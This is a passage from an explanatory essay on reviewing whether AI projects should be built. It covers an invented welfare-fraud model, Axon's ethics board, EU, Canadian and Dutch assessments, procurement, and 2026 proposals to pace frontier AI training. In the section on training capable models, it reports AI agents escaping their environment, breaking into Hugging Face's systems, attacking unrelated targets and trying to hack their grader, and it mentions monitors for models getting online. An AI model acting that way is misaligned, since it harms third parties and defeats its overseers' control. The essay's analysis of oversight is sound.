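One example is a child abuse hotline, where a worker decides which reports to investigate. The worker would ask an oracle whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records show only whether somebody reported the family again or whether officials later removed the child from home. Someone may report a family again when the child is safe, and harm may go unreported. Poorer families and families of colour are also more likely to be reported again than other families at the same level of risk. Removals are a poor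 substitute too, because the agency has this information only for families it investigated.

The agency's own decisions also make its records harder to interpret. When it investigates a family and provides help, the child may stay safe because of that help. A model trained on many such cases may rate similar families as low-risk and recommend against investigating them. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this, but only if reviewers notice the problem.

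Coston and Kawakami also want reviewers to ask whether the data are relevant to the decision. Each fact about a person should have a plausible connection to the outcome, though it need not be a direct cause. The people in the records should also resemble those the model will score. Researchers studying New York police stops found that error rates could be equal across groups among the people police had stopped, yet differ significantly among all city residents.

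These questions belong to a five-part protocol that begins by describing the decision and ends by weighing any faults in the model against benefits such as efficiency. The protocol is only a sketch that nobody had tried when the paper appeared. Coston and Kawakami stress that a model could pass all these checks and still be unjustified.

### An invented review of a fraud tool

A developer at a public agency told Kawakami and colleagues that leaders had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any. The leaders seemed to think the idea was "cool", but the developer realised that the model would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate. The invented example below shows how reviewers could spot such a problem with simple arithmetic.

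The invented city receives 10,000 welfare applications a year, of which 200, or 2%, are fraudulent. A vendor offers a model that catches 70% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 630 applicants, made up of 140 of the 200 fraudulent ones and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. The vendor can truthfully say that the model is wrong about only one honest applicant in 20, but 78% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, because honest applicants outnumber dishonest ones 49 to 1.

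An agency can miss a problem with an automated system for years. Kawakami and colleagues cite Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, which the state used for more than two years before discovering that it had falsely flagged over 90% of its cases.

The reviewers need something to compare the model with. Suppose caseworkers now send 200 applications a year to investigators and are right in 30 cases. The city could hire more caseworkers who choose equally well, or pick applications at random.

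| Option | Investigations | Fraudulent applications found | Honest applicants investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present caseworkers | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| More caseworkers | 630 | 95 | 535 |
| Random checks | 630 | 13 | 617 |
| Model | 630 | 140 | 490 |

For the same number of investigations, the model finds the most fraud and leads to the fewest investigations of honest people, so the reviewers should not dismiss it. But much of its advantage over current practice comes from tripling the number of investigations, and the vendor's price does not cover the extra ones. If the city can still afford only 200 investigations and picks them at random from the flagged applications, it will find about 44 cases of fraud, 14 more than now. It would find more by investigating the highest-scoring applications first if the model's highest scores were its most reliable, which the reviewers could ask the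 vendor to show.

A clearer form would prevent some honest mistakes but would do nothing about deliberate fraud. Suppose that 800 applicants a year are overpaid because of honest mistakes, and that a better form would prevent a quarter of these overpayments. The city would avoid 200 wrong payments without investigating anybody, compared with 140 frauds caught by the model. Fraud might cost more per case, so the reviewers would need to know the sums involved. Besides choosing people to investigate, extra caseworkers could phone applicants about unclear answers and correct mistakes before the city pays.

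These figures depend on how common fraud is, which the city may not know. If the true rate were 1%, the model would flag 565 people, of whom about 70, or one in eight, would have committed fraud. Random checks catch little fraud, but they are a good way to measure how common it is because nobody's suspicions affect who is chosen. A sample of 500 applications would contain about ten fraudulent ones, enough to suggest a true rate between 1% and 4%. It would also mean checking about 490 honest people, as many as the model would wrongly flag in a year. The city should therefore run the random checks only once, make them as light as it can, and keep paying people in the meantime.

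On these figures, the review should reject the model as proposed. It should recommend the clearer form immediately, then the random sample, and more caseworkers if mistakes remain common. The vendor could return if the sample showed that fraud was frequent and expensive, and if the city agreed that a flag would lead to a phone call while payments continued. The city should then first run a trial comparing the model with its own caseworkers. A review in a city that already had good evidence of costly fraud could reasonably go straight to the trial.

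The table leaves out residents who never apply. If the prospect of being scored kept 150 eligible people from applying, more people would lose money they were owed than the model would catch cheating. Some reviewers may also think it wrong to treat every applicant as a suspect, whatever the numbers. The final report should list that objection among its counter-arguments even if most of the group rejects it.

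### How reviews fail

A review can do little once managers have committed money to a project. Kawakami and colleagues note that agencies often put off discussing data and technical limits until a team has invested in an idea and is reluctant to consider others. One community advocate described being asked for feedback on tools that already existed. In the invented city, the review should take place before anyone signs a contract, and reviewers should compare the form, the caseworkers and the model as alternative uses of the same budget.

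Even an early review may leave out the people who decide what gets built, and they could overturn its conclusion. Most of the professionals in Jung and colleagues' workshops had no say in which new products their employers developed. The few who did said that board members or investors often overruled them in favour of ambitious, risky ideas, and that senior executives tended to assume that enough effort would solve any technical problem.

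Some reviews hear only from supporters, because the people who know most about a proposal usually want it to go ahead, and a hurried facilitator will invite them first. A frontline worker told Kawakami and colleagues that attendance at workshops should be compulsory, because busy staff would skip voluntary ones and leave a self-selected group. The same worker suggested that frontline staff meet separately and write down their concerns, because many social workers would find it daunting to object in front of managers. Raji and colleagues recommend including independent experts and members of marginalised groups, who may notice assumptions that everyone inside the company shares. The invented city could also ask an opponent of the fraud tool to write the case against it.

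Reviews can also become a formality. Coston and Kawakami criticise checklists that ask whether a team has done everything necessary before release, because such checklists treat release as the normal outcome and encourage people to dismiss concerns. Kawakami and colleagues tried to write questions that nobody could answer with yes or no, but several still can be, including one on whether the agency can reduce bias in the model. An organisation could check whether its reviews have become a formality by counting the proposals they have rejected or substantially changed. A count of zero would be a bad sign, although it may also mean that a strict review discourages people from submitting their worst ideas.

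### Axon's ethics board

Other reviews are early, well informed and critical, but have no power to stop a project. One example was the AI ethics board at Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. The board was purely advisory, and its 12 members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials.

Axon's AI ethics board spent more than a year considering a plan for drones armed with Tasers. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the company proposed a small pilot program in which police would use a drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the program. It knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also set out the controls needed to run the program responsibly.

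Later that month a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to install Taser drones, linked to surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Smith believed the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

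Nine board members resigned on June 6, and Axon temporarily paused the project. In 2023 the company said that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Axon had not shipped any Taser drones as of its 2022–23 annual report. The Markup found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. A new advisory council, led by an Axon executive, reviews a limited number of products each year and had published no reports on the site.

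A veto might have stopped the pilot if Axon had respected it. But the company broke its promise to consult the board when it announced the larger plan, and it could have broken a promise to obey the board too, unless someone outside the company could enforce it. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was among those who resigned, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because commercial pressure can easily override ethics.

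There is still a good case for advisory boards. The members who resigned from Axon's board said it had kept facial recognition out of the company's products, led Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and persuaded the company to support laws on licence plate readers. The board also saw products that Axon was only considering, and could warn the public and legislators about them. If a board could veto products, a company might not show it such plans, or might fill it with people unlikely to use the veto.

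Advisers also have influence because they can resign. The resignations attracted national attention, and Axon paused the drones the same day, although it had been free to ignore the vote. The threat of resignation works best when members are well known, can publish their advice without the company's permission, and are willing to leave, though they can carry it out only once.

The board's best-known success, Axon's 2019 decision to follow its advice and give up facial recognition, did not last. In December 2025, Axon began testing the technology with police in Edmonton, Canada. The Daily Herald reports that Smith described the pilot as "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. Friedman, by then a former chair, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny.

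## Laws, purchasing rules and funding conditions

Axon could ignore its ethics board because nobody outside the company could enforce the board's advice. Governments, public buyers and funders have more power over a project whose developers want to continue, because they can ban a use, require an assessment, refuse to buy, or withhold money. The measures below differ mainly in when they apply, with the heaviest penalties coming late.

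| Measure | Who can stop the project | When | On what evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU prohibitions | Regulators | At sale, supply or use | The system's purpose, design and use | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | The organisation that will use the system | Before first use | Its own account of the risks | Depends on the country |
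| Canadian assessment | The department or, for the riskiest systems, a committee of ministers | At the start of design and before launch | The department's answers to a questionnaire | Administrative measures |
| Dutch assessment | The public body itself | Ideally before development | A structured discussion among staff | None |
| City purchasing | Purchasing or technology staff, and sometimes the council | Before the city signs a contract | Mostly the vendor's answers | The vendor loses the sale |
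| Stanford's review | A panel of academics | Before the grant is paid | The researchers' statement of risks | No grant money |

### What the EU prohibits

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning AI projects for their purpose. Article 5 forbids practices including reading the emotions of workers or students (except for medical or safety reasons) and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also forbids some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or personality and treats them worse as a result.

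Most of the bans in Article 5 cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service, or using it, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. Article 5 does not forbid developing such a system. "Putting into service" includes starting to use a system that an organisation made for itself, so an employer that develops cameras to read its workers' emotions breaks the law when it starts using them, not when it develops them.

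The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, too. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. If the Act had been in force, Amsterdam's first test of Smart Check, on the previous year's applications, would probably have been exempt, but the pilot on new applications would not have been.

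These exemptions largely answer the objection that bans deter research, because a university can still study how well software reads emotions. But they also let a company develop a forbidden product for years before a regulator can intervene. A sensible company will not pay to develop a product it cannot sell, so the ban should still influence many decisions to build. That influence is weaker when a product also has lawful uses. For example, the ban on reading emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so a company could develop the software for shops, and an employer could misuse it later.

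The Act defines "the market" as the EU market, so Article 5 does not stop a European company from building a forbidden system and selling it only abroad. Moving abroad does not help a company that wants European customers, because the Act also covers foreign suppliers to the EU and foreign systems whose output people use there. The law therefore protects people in Europe much better than people elsewhere. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

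Some of the categories are vague. One form of the social scoring ban depends on whether the resulting treatment is "unjustified or disproportionate". Another ban covers software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime, but only if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Opponents of the invented city's fraud tool could argue that it does this. The city could reply that the tool looks for errors in a claim and that investigators then check the facts. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, and notes that the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. This uncertainty may put cautious organisations off harmless projects while bolder ones go ahead. But if the wording were more precise, developers could design a product to fall just outside it.

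The Act does require outside approval in advance in one case, when police want to use live facial recognition to identify people in public places. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and persuade a court or an independent authority that each use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours and stop if it is refused. The approval covers each use of the system, not the decision to build it.

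The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, smaller companies face the lower of the two limits, and each member state decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined. The invented city might therefore risk much less than its vendor.

Regulators have been slow to use these powers. The first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them, and that responsibility was split among many national bodies. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act more generally on 2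 August 2026. The lack of cases does not prove that the bans have failed, because companies may have dropped prohibited products without any regulator recording it.

### The ban on nudification apps

The newest prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed to it after an outcry over sexualised pictures people had made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. An app designed to undress people in photographs is a clear example of a purpose harm, because a more accurate app would do more damage.

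The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from releasing a system intended to make such material. Under the Act, intention depends on what the company writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a company could try to avoid the ban by calling its product a photo editor. The regulation therefore also prohibits releasing a system, whatever its stated purpose, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Such measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

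An organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the forbidden material. A private individual using an app at home is not a "deployer" under the Act, although criminal law may apply.

Here too, lawmakers did not restrict development itself. The regulation's preamble says the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. For an app with no other purpose, the rule is in practice almost a ban on building, because nobody can lawfully sell the app in the EU. Developers of a general image generator instead have to build it more safely. Under this law, the critics' argument therefore applies to some systems and the case for later changes to others, depending on whether the product is worth having once the harm is removed.

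The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the ban is meant to address real harms but calls it rushed. It also objects that lawmakers bypassed the Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. Lawmakers had reason to hurry because these apps were already in wide use, but a law passed only after a scandal does little for the first people harmed.

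### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

The AI Act allows most systems that could seriously affect people's lives, but classes them as "high-risk" and attaches duties to them. Its list of high-risk systems includes tools that help a public authority decide who receives welfare benefits. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the listed systems. Organisations that use certain credit and insurance tools will have to do the same.

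The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* sets out what the assessment must contain:

- how the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what harm they might suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

No item on this list covers whether the organisation needs the system or has considered an alternative. The organisation must send its results to a regulator but does not have to wait for permission. The hypothetical city could admit that its fraud tool will wrongly flag hundreds of applicants, name a caseworker to oversee it, set up a complaints desk and then switch the tool on. The assessment also comes late, after the city has built or chosen a system.

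The Digital Omnibus has delayed the duty as well. The rules for listed uses such as welfare and hiring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Systems already in use when the rules start are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that launched a welfare tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it had to comply. This rewards agencies for installing systems early, when critics of entrenchment most want them to pause.

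Another amendment lets organisations reuse parts of the assessment that EU data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi warns that this shortcut could lead organisations to treat fundamental rights as only a matter of data protection. The older assessment is more demanding in one respect, because organisations must consider whether using the data is necessary and proportionate to the purpose, but they can still take the purpose as given. The invented city would have to explain why it needs applicants' records to look for false claims, but it wouldn't have to explain why it is looking for them.

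Weak penalties make the fundamental rights assessment more likely to become a formality. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching certain duties, but carrying out the assessment is not one of them. Member states must set their own penalties for other breaches, so a city that skipped the assessment might pay a fine in one country but not in another.

### The Canadian and Dutch assessments

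Since 2020, a Canadian directive has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate all or part of an administrative decision about people outside government. Staff fill it in at the start of the design phase, then again before launch to check that their answers still describe the system. Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025), in *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, count 51 questions about risks and 34 about measures to reduce them.

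The questionnaire requires staff to explain why the department wants to automate, say whether they considered a process without automation, and describe what would happen if they did not deploy the system. None of these answers stops a project by itself. The tool turns the answers into a score and assigns one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision in each case. At the highest, the department also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, before operating the system.

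Departments score their own projects, and the score can determine whether a system may decide without a person. A project with 54% of the maximum risk score belongs to the third level. If it also earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off its risk score, which moves it to the second level, where full automation is allowed. A department that wants full automation therefore has a reason to describe its safeguards generously.

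Outsiders learn about compliance mainly from the assessments that departments publish. In 2024 Joanna Redden, who worked on the study of cancelled public systems described earlier, launched a register of about 300 automated tools that the Canadian government had used or tried. Departments had published only about 20 assessments by then. Many of the 300 tools did not need one, because the directive excludes older systems and those that play no part in decisions about the public. The gap therefore shows how little of the government's use of AI the assessment covers, rather than how many departments broke the rules. A department that fails to comply faces administrative measures within government, not a fine.

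The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021, gives more weight to the question of need. In the first part, the group doing the assessment discusses why a public body wants an algorithm, what problem it should solve, which public values are at stake and whether there is a legal basis. The group discusses the data, the model and how staff will use the results only after answering these questions. In the last part, it identifies the fundamental rights that the algorithm would affect. If the algorithm would infringe one, the group asks whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the infringement.

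The method asks why a public body wants an algorithm, so it works best before the body has committed itself, when it can still drop the idea if it has no good reason. But nobody outside the body has to approve the result. In 2022 the Dutch parliament passed a motion calling for a compulsory assessment before public bodies use algorithms to judge people or make decisions about them, but the motion did not make this law. The Utrecht researchers later supported 15 trials of the method in government organisations. Those organisations volunteered, so the trials can show whether the method is workable, but not how many other public bodies ignore it.

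An assessment with good questions can still fail if the organisation that wants the system also judges the answers. Amsterdam assessed Smart Check's effects on human rights and went ahead despite the Participation Council's objections. A stronger rule would combine the Dutch questions with the Canadian requirement for outside approval, and apply both before an agency signs a contract. It would also need to exempt minor tools such as spelling checkers, because officials who had to approve every project would soon stop reading the forms.

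### Buying as a decision to build

A city that buys an AI system has decided to use AI to address a problem, even though a vendor writes the code. It can prevent local harm by not signing the contract. Johnson and colleagues, who studied seven US cities, report that in a formal purchase the city publishes a request, vendors send proposals, and employees score them. In one city, ten employees gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then chose up to three vendors for a demonstration.

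Scoring like this can find the best vendor, but a city that requests software has already assumed it needs software. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled product. Once harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city struggled to reach its vendor and then learned that its contract included only five support calls. In some cities the council must approve every contract, which gives elected representatives a chance to object, but in others the council has no such role.

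Many purchases bypass even this process, including those below the cost thresholds mentioned earlier. One purchasing director said cities set these thresholds to "triage risk", assuming that expensive projects are the dangerous ones, but price is a poor measure of harm. If the vendor in the invented city charged $400 a month, an official might be able to pay with a government purchasing card, and the tool would still flag 630 people a year. Gifts, such as the predictive policing software Palantir donated to New Orleans, can also avoid review. Cities can also adopt another government's contract without renegotiating it.

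Cities sometimes get AI without buying it, when a vendor adds it to software they already use. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others could not switch off new features in software they depended on. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by routes that often avoid the usual checks. Their interviews, mainly in larger cities, make this believable but cannot establish what share of AI arrives this way.

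When a purchase does go to review, the result depends on whether the reviewer can refuse it. A technology official, given the pseudonym Rebecca, worked in a city that required approval for every AI system. She turned down one product because the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Johnson and colleagues suggest that cities could give reviewers explicit power to reject a system because of the harm it might do.

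Even a reviewer with that power needs evidence, and most of it belongs to the vendor. Vendors refused to say how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups, or whether they would train models on the city's data. Some cities did not know what to ask. One team did not discuss the risk of wrong answers with the vendor before buying a chatbot. Other officials received accuracy figures but did not know how high a good figure would be.

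Eslami and colleagues, some of whom conducted the interviews, turned the findings into guidance for local governments. They recommend that cities review every AI acquisition, including free tools, and require vendors to disclose any AI they use or add later. San José and Tempe, Arizona, already require reviews. Tempe's chief diversity officer helped assess a camera-based AI tool for the public safety department and propose limits on its use.

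According to the guidance, a risk assessment can begin when staff have only a possible use in mind, before they have chosen a vendor or product. It is much like the voluntary go/no-go reviews in the previous section, except that the buyer can withhold a purchase order.

Reviewing every proposal could overwhelm a small office, and tired reviewers tend to approve things. Eslami and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. One city keeps a list of approved tools that employees can use without a new review. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, sorts proposals by how severe the harm could be and whether people can opt out. A grammar checker would pass quickly. A welfare tool would get a full review, because a mistake can leave someone unable to pay rent and applicants cannot take their claim to another city.

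A vendor that loses a sale because of one city's purchasing rules can try the next town, which is a local version of the relocation problem. Cities have tried to gain leverage by sharing standard questions and contract terms through the coalition, but many vendors still refuse to cooperate. Johnson and colleagues therefore doubt that buyers can regulate the market alone, and raise direct regulation of vendors as an alternative. A city that refuses to buy still protects its own residents, even if the vendor sells elsewhere.

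### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Funders can intervene even earlier, before researchers have the money to start. American universities have boards that review research on human subjects, but under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board might check that volunteers agreed to be photographed for a facial recognition system but not ask how governments would use the system.

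*Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, describes how Stanford University tried to fill this gap. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must write a short statement on how their project could harm society or particular groups, and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and may ask for changes or further discussion. The panel then makes a recommendation to the funder, and the university releases no money until the process is complete.

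In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme at Stanford, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for further work on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, misuse of the results, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who responded to a later survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

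That last result is some evidence against the fear that such reviews deter research, though the respondents had applied for the funding and might want more. Because there were so few of them, the researchers put the plausible range for the 58% figure at 37% to 77%. They measured what people said about their plans, not whether the finished research did less harm.

All 41 proposals eventually passed. The panel may have improved weak proposals until they deserved support, or it may have been willing to approve almost anything. We can't tell which from the approval rate alone, since even a panel that rejects one proposal in 20 on average would have about a 12% chance of approving 41 in a row (0.95⁴¹ ≈ 0.12). The panel's requests for changes suggest that the review was more than a formality, but they changed how researchers would do their projects, and there is no sign that any researcher gave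 one up. A better test would be to give such a panel some proposals that independent experts think should not go ahead.

The design also suits academic research better than commercial work, because a professor who needs a grant has a strong reason to answer the panel, while a company with its own money never has to apply. Researchers who dislike the conditions can also look for another funder, although they would have to write another application and might wait months for the result. A national research agency could partly prevent this by asking every applicant the same questions, but it would need enough reviewers to read thousands of statements as carefully as Stanford's panel read 41.

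## Deciding whether to train a more capable general-purpose model

Stanford's panel could ask researchers what each project was for. A company planning its next general-purpose model has no comparable answer, because it wants the model to do better than the last one at almost everything. If the invented city asks such a model to rank benefit claims by how suspicious they look, the purpose harm comes from the city's decision, so the city should hold the go/no-go review.

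The maker, unlike the city, still controls training, which roughly determines what a model can do. A model that is very good at programming can also find ways to break into computers, even if no one at the company wanted that. Reviewers of a training run therefore have to ask what the model might be able to do and whether people could control it.

Some harms could also occur before the model has any customers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own) escaped the environment OpenAI was running them in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears that more capable agents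 with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent this attack.

### Training, internal use and release

Companies train these models in two main steps. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. The company can then use the model for its own work, sometimes for months, before selling access to it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the newest scored well above the best model it had released.

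Internal use matters because companies use their models to help build the next ones. If AI did this work without people, the process would be full *recursive self-improvement*, and capabilities might grow faster than anyone could check them.

Training, internal use and release are therefore separate decisions, and Anthropic has recently delayed or restricted each. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Of these measures, only the delay in pretraining postpones the new capabilities themselves. The pause in releases keeps a model away from criminals but does not limit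 what the model might do inside the company.

OpenAI also describes different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, models train without an internet connection, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is the closest these plans come to a go/no-go review, but it would take place after the model has been partly trained.

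Reviewers who meet before pretraining face a severe version of Collingridge's dilemma, because developers can forecast how strong a model will be overall but not exactly which abilities it will have. Amodei makes a related argument that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believes an extra year or two now would be far more useful.

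### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering data

A developer might instead train the stronger model without the material that makes it dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's report *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

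The result is some evidence for filtering training data. Moonshot kept its product, and the model's failure rate on the test doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But on this test, training a stronger model raised hacking ability far more than filtering lowered it. Without the filter, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, and the filter removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

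A plausible explanation is that hacking depends largely on general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse for ordinary programmers. One comparison cannot establish this, because a stricter filter might have done more. The scores also don't show whether real attacks became harder, how much less useful the model became to people who defend networks, or whether Moonshot should have trained it at all. That last question depends on the model's benefits and on what help attackers could already get elsewhere.

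On 4 November, Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the model further on the material that was filtered out, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. Filtering may remain effective for longer in a model that stays on its maker's servers.

### The 2026 proposals

Several proposals from 2026 would limit the training or internal use of advanced models as well as their release. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society may need "the option to buy time" but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but does not ask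 anyone to slow down yet. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Amodei proposed legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. A company would have to assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a defined procedure.

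Giving regulators the power to block training would go well beyond holding back releases, which US officials have already done. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Even the EU's prohibitions apply only when someone sells, supplies or uses a system. A regulator who blocked training would also have to rely on forecasts, because no one can test a model before it is trained.

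OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put forward their own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that does what they intend, if it were far beyond their understanding. This risk is the closest counterpart to a purpose harm for a model with no single purpose, because making the model behave better would not remove it.

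They suggest setting the thresholds with a measure called perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks perplexity is inadequate by itself.

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

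| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | AI that automates AI research | Governments, through an international effort | None yet, since the letter asks for the tools |
| Amodei's legislation | The start of training or internal use, and capability thresholds | The US government, with licensed testers | Power to block training, internal use and release |
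| Altman and Brockman's limits | Each new capability threshold | AI companies, by agreement | The companies' own commitments |
| Kaplan's reply | Ability after training, skill at evading monitors, and the speed-up of AI research | Whoever runs the pacing scheme | None of its own |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or listed precursor traits | Congress, which would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | A legal ban |

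Only Amodei's plan and the Act would bind a company that disagreed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a public threshold would at least let outsiders see when a company crossed it. But a company that sets its own limit, judges its own safeguards and can loosen the limit later is in much the same position as Axon with its ethics board.

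### Defining the threshold

Any limit on capability needs a measure, and perplexity is one that developers already use. As a model processes a text it has not seen before, it gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word or part that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of ¼ has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model that always gives the right word a probability of ⅓ has a loss of about 1.10 and a perplexity of 3.

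Kaplan mainly objects that loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

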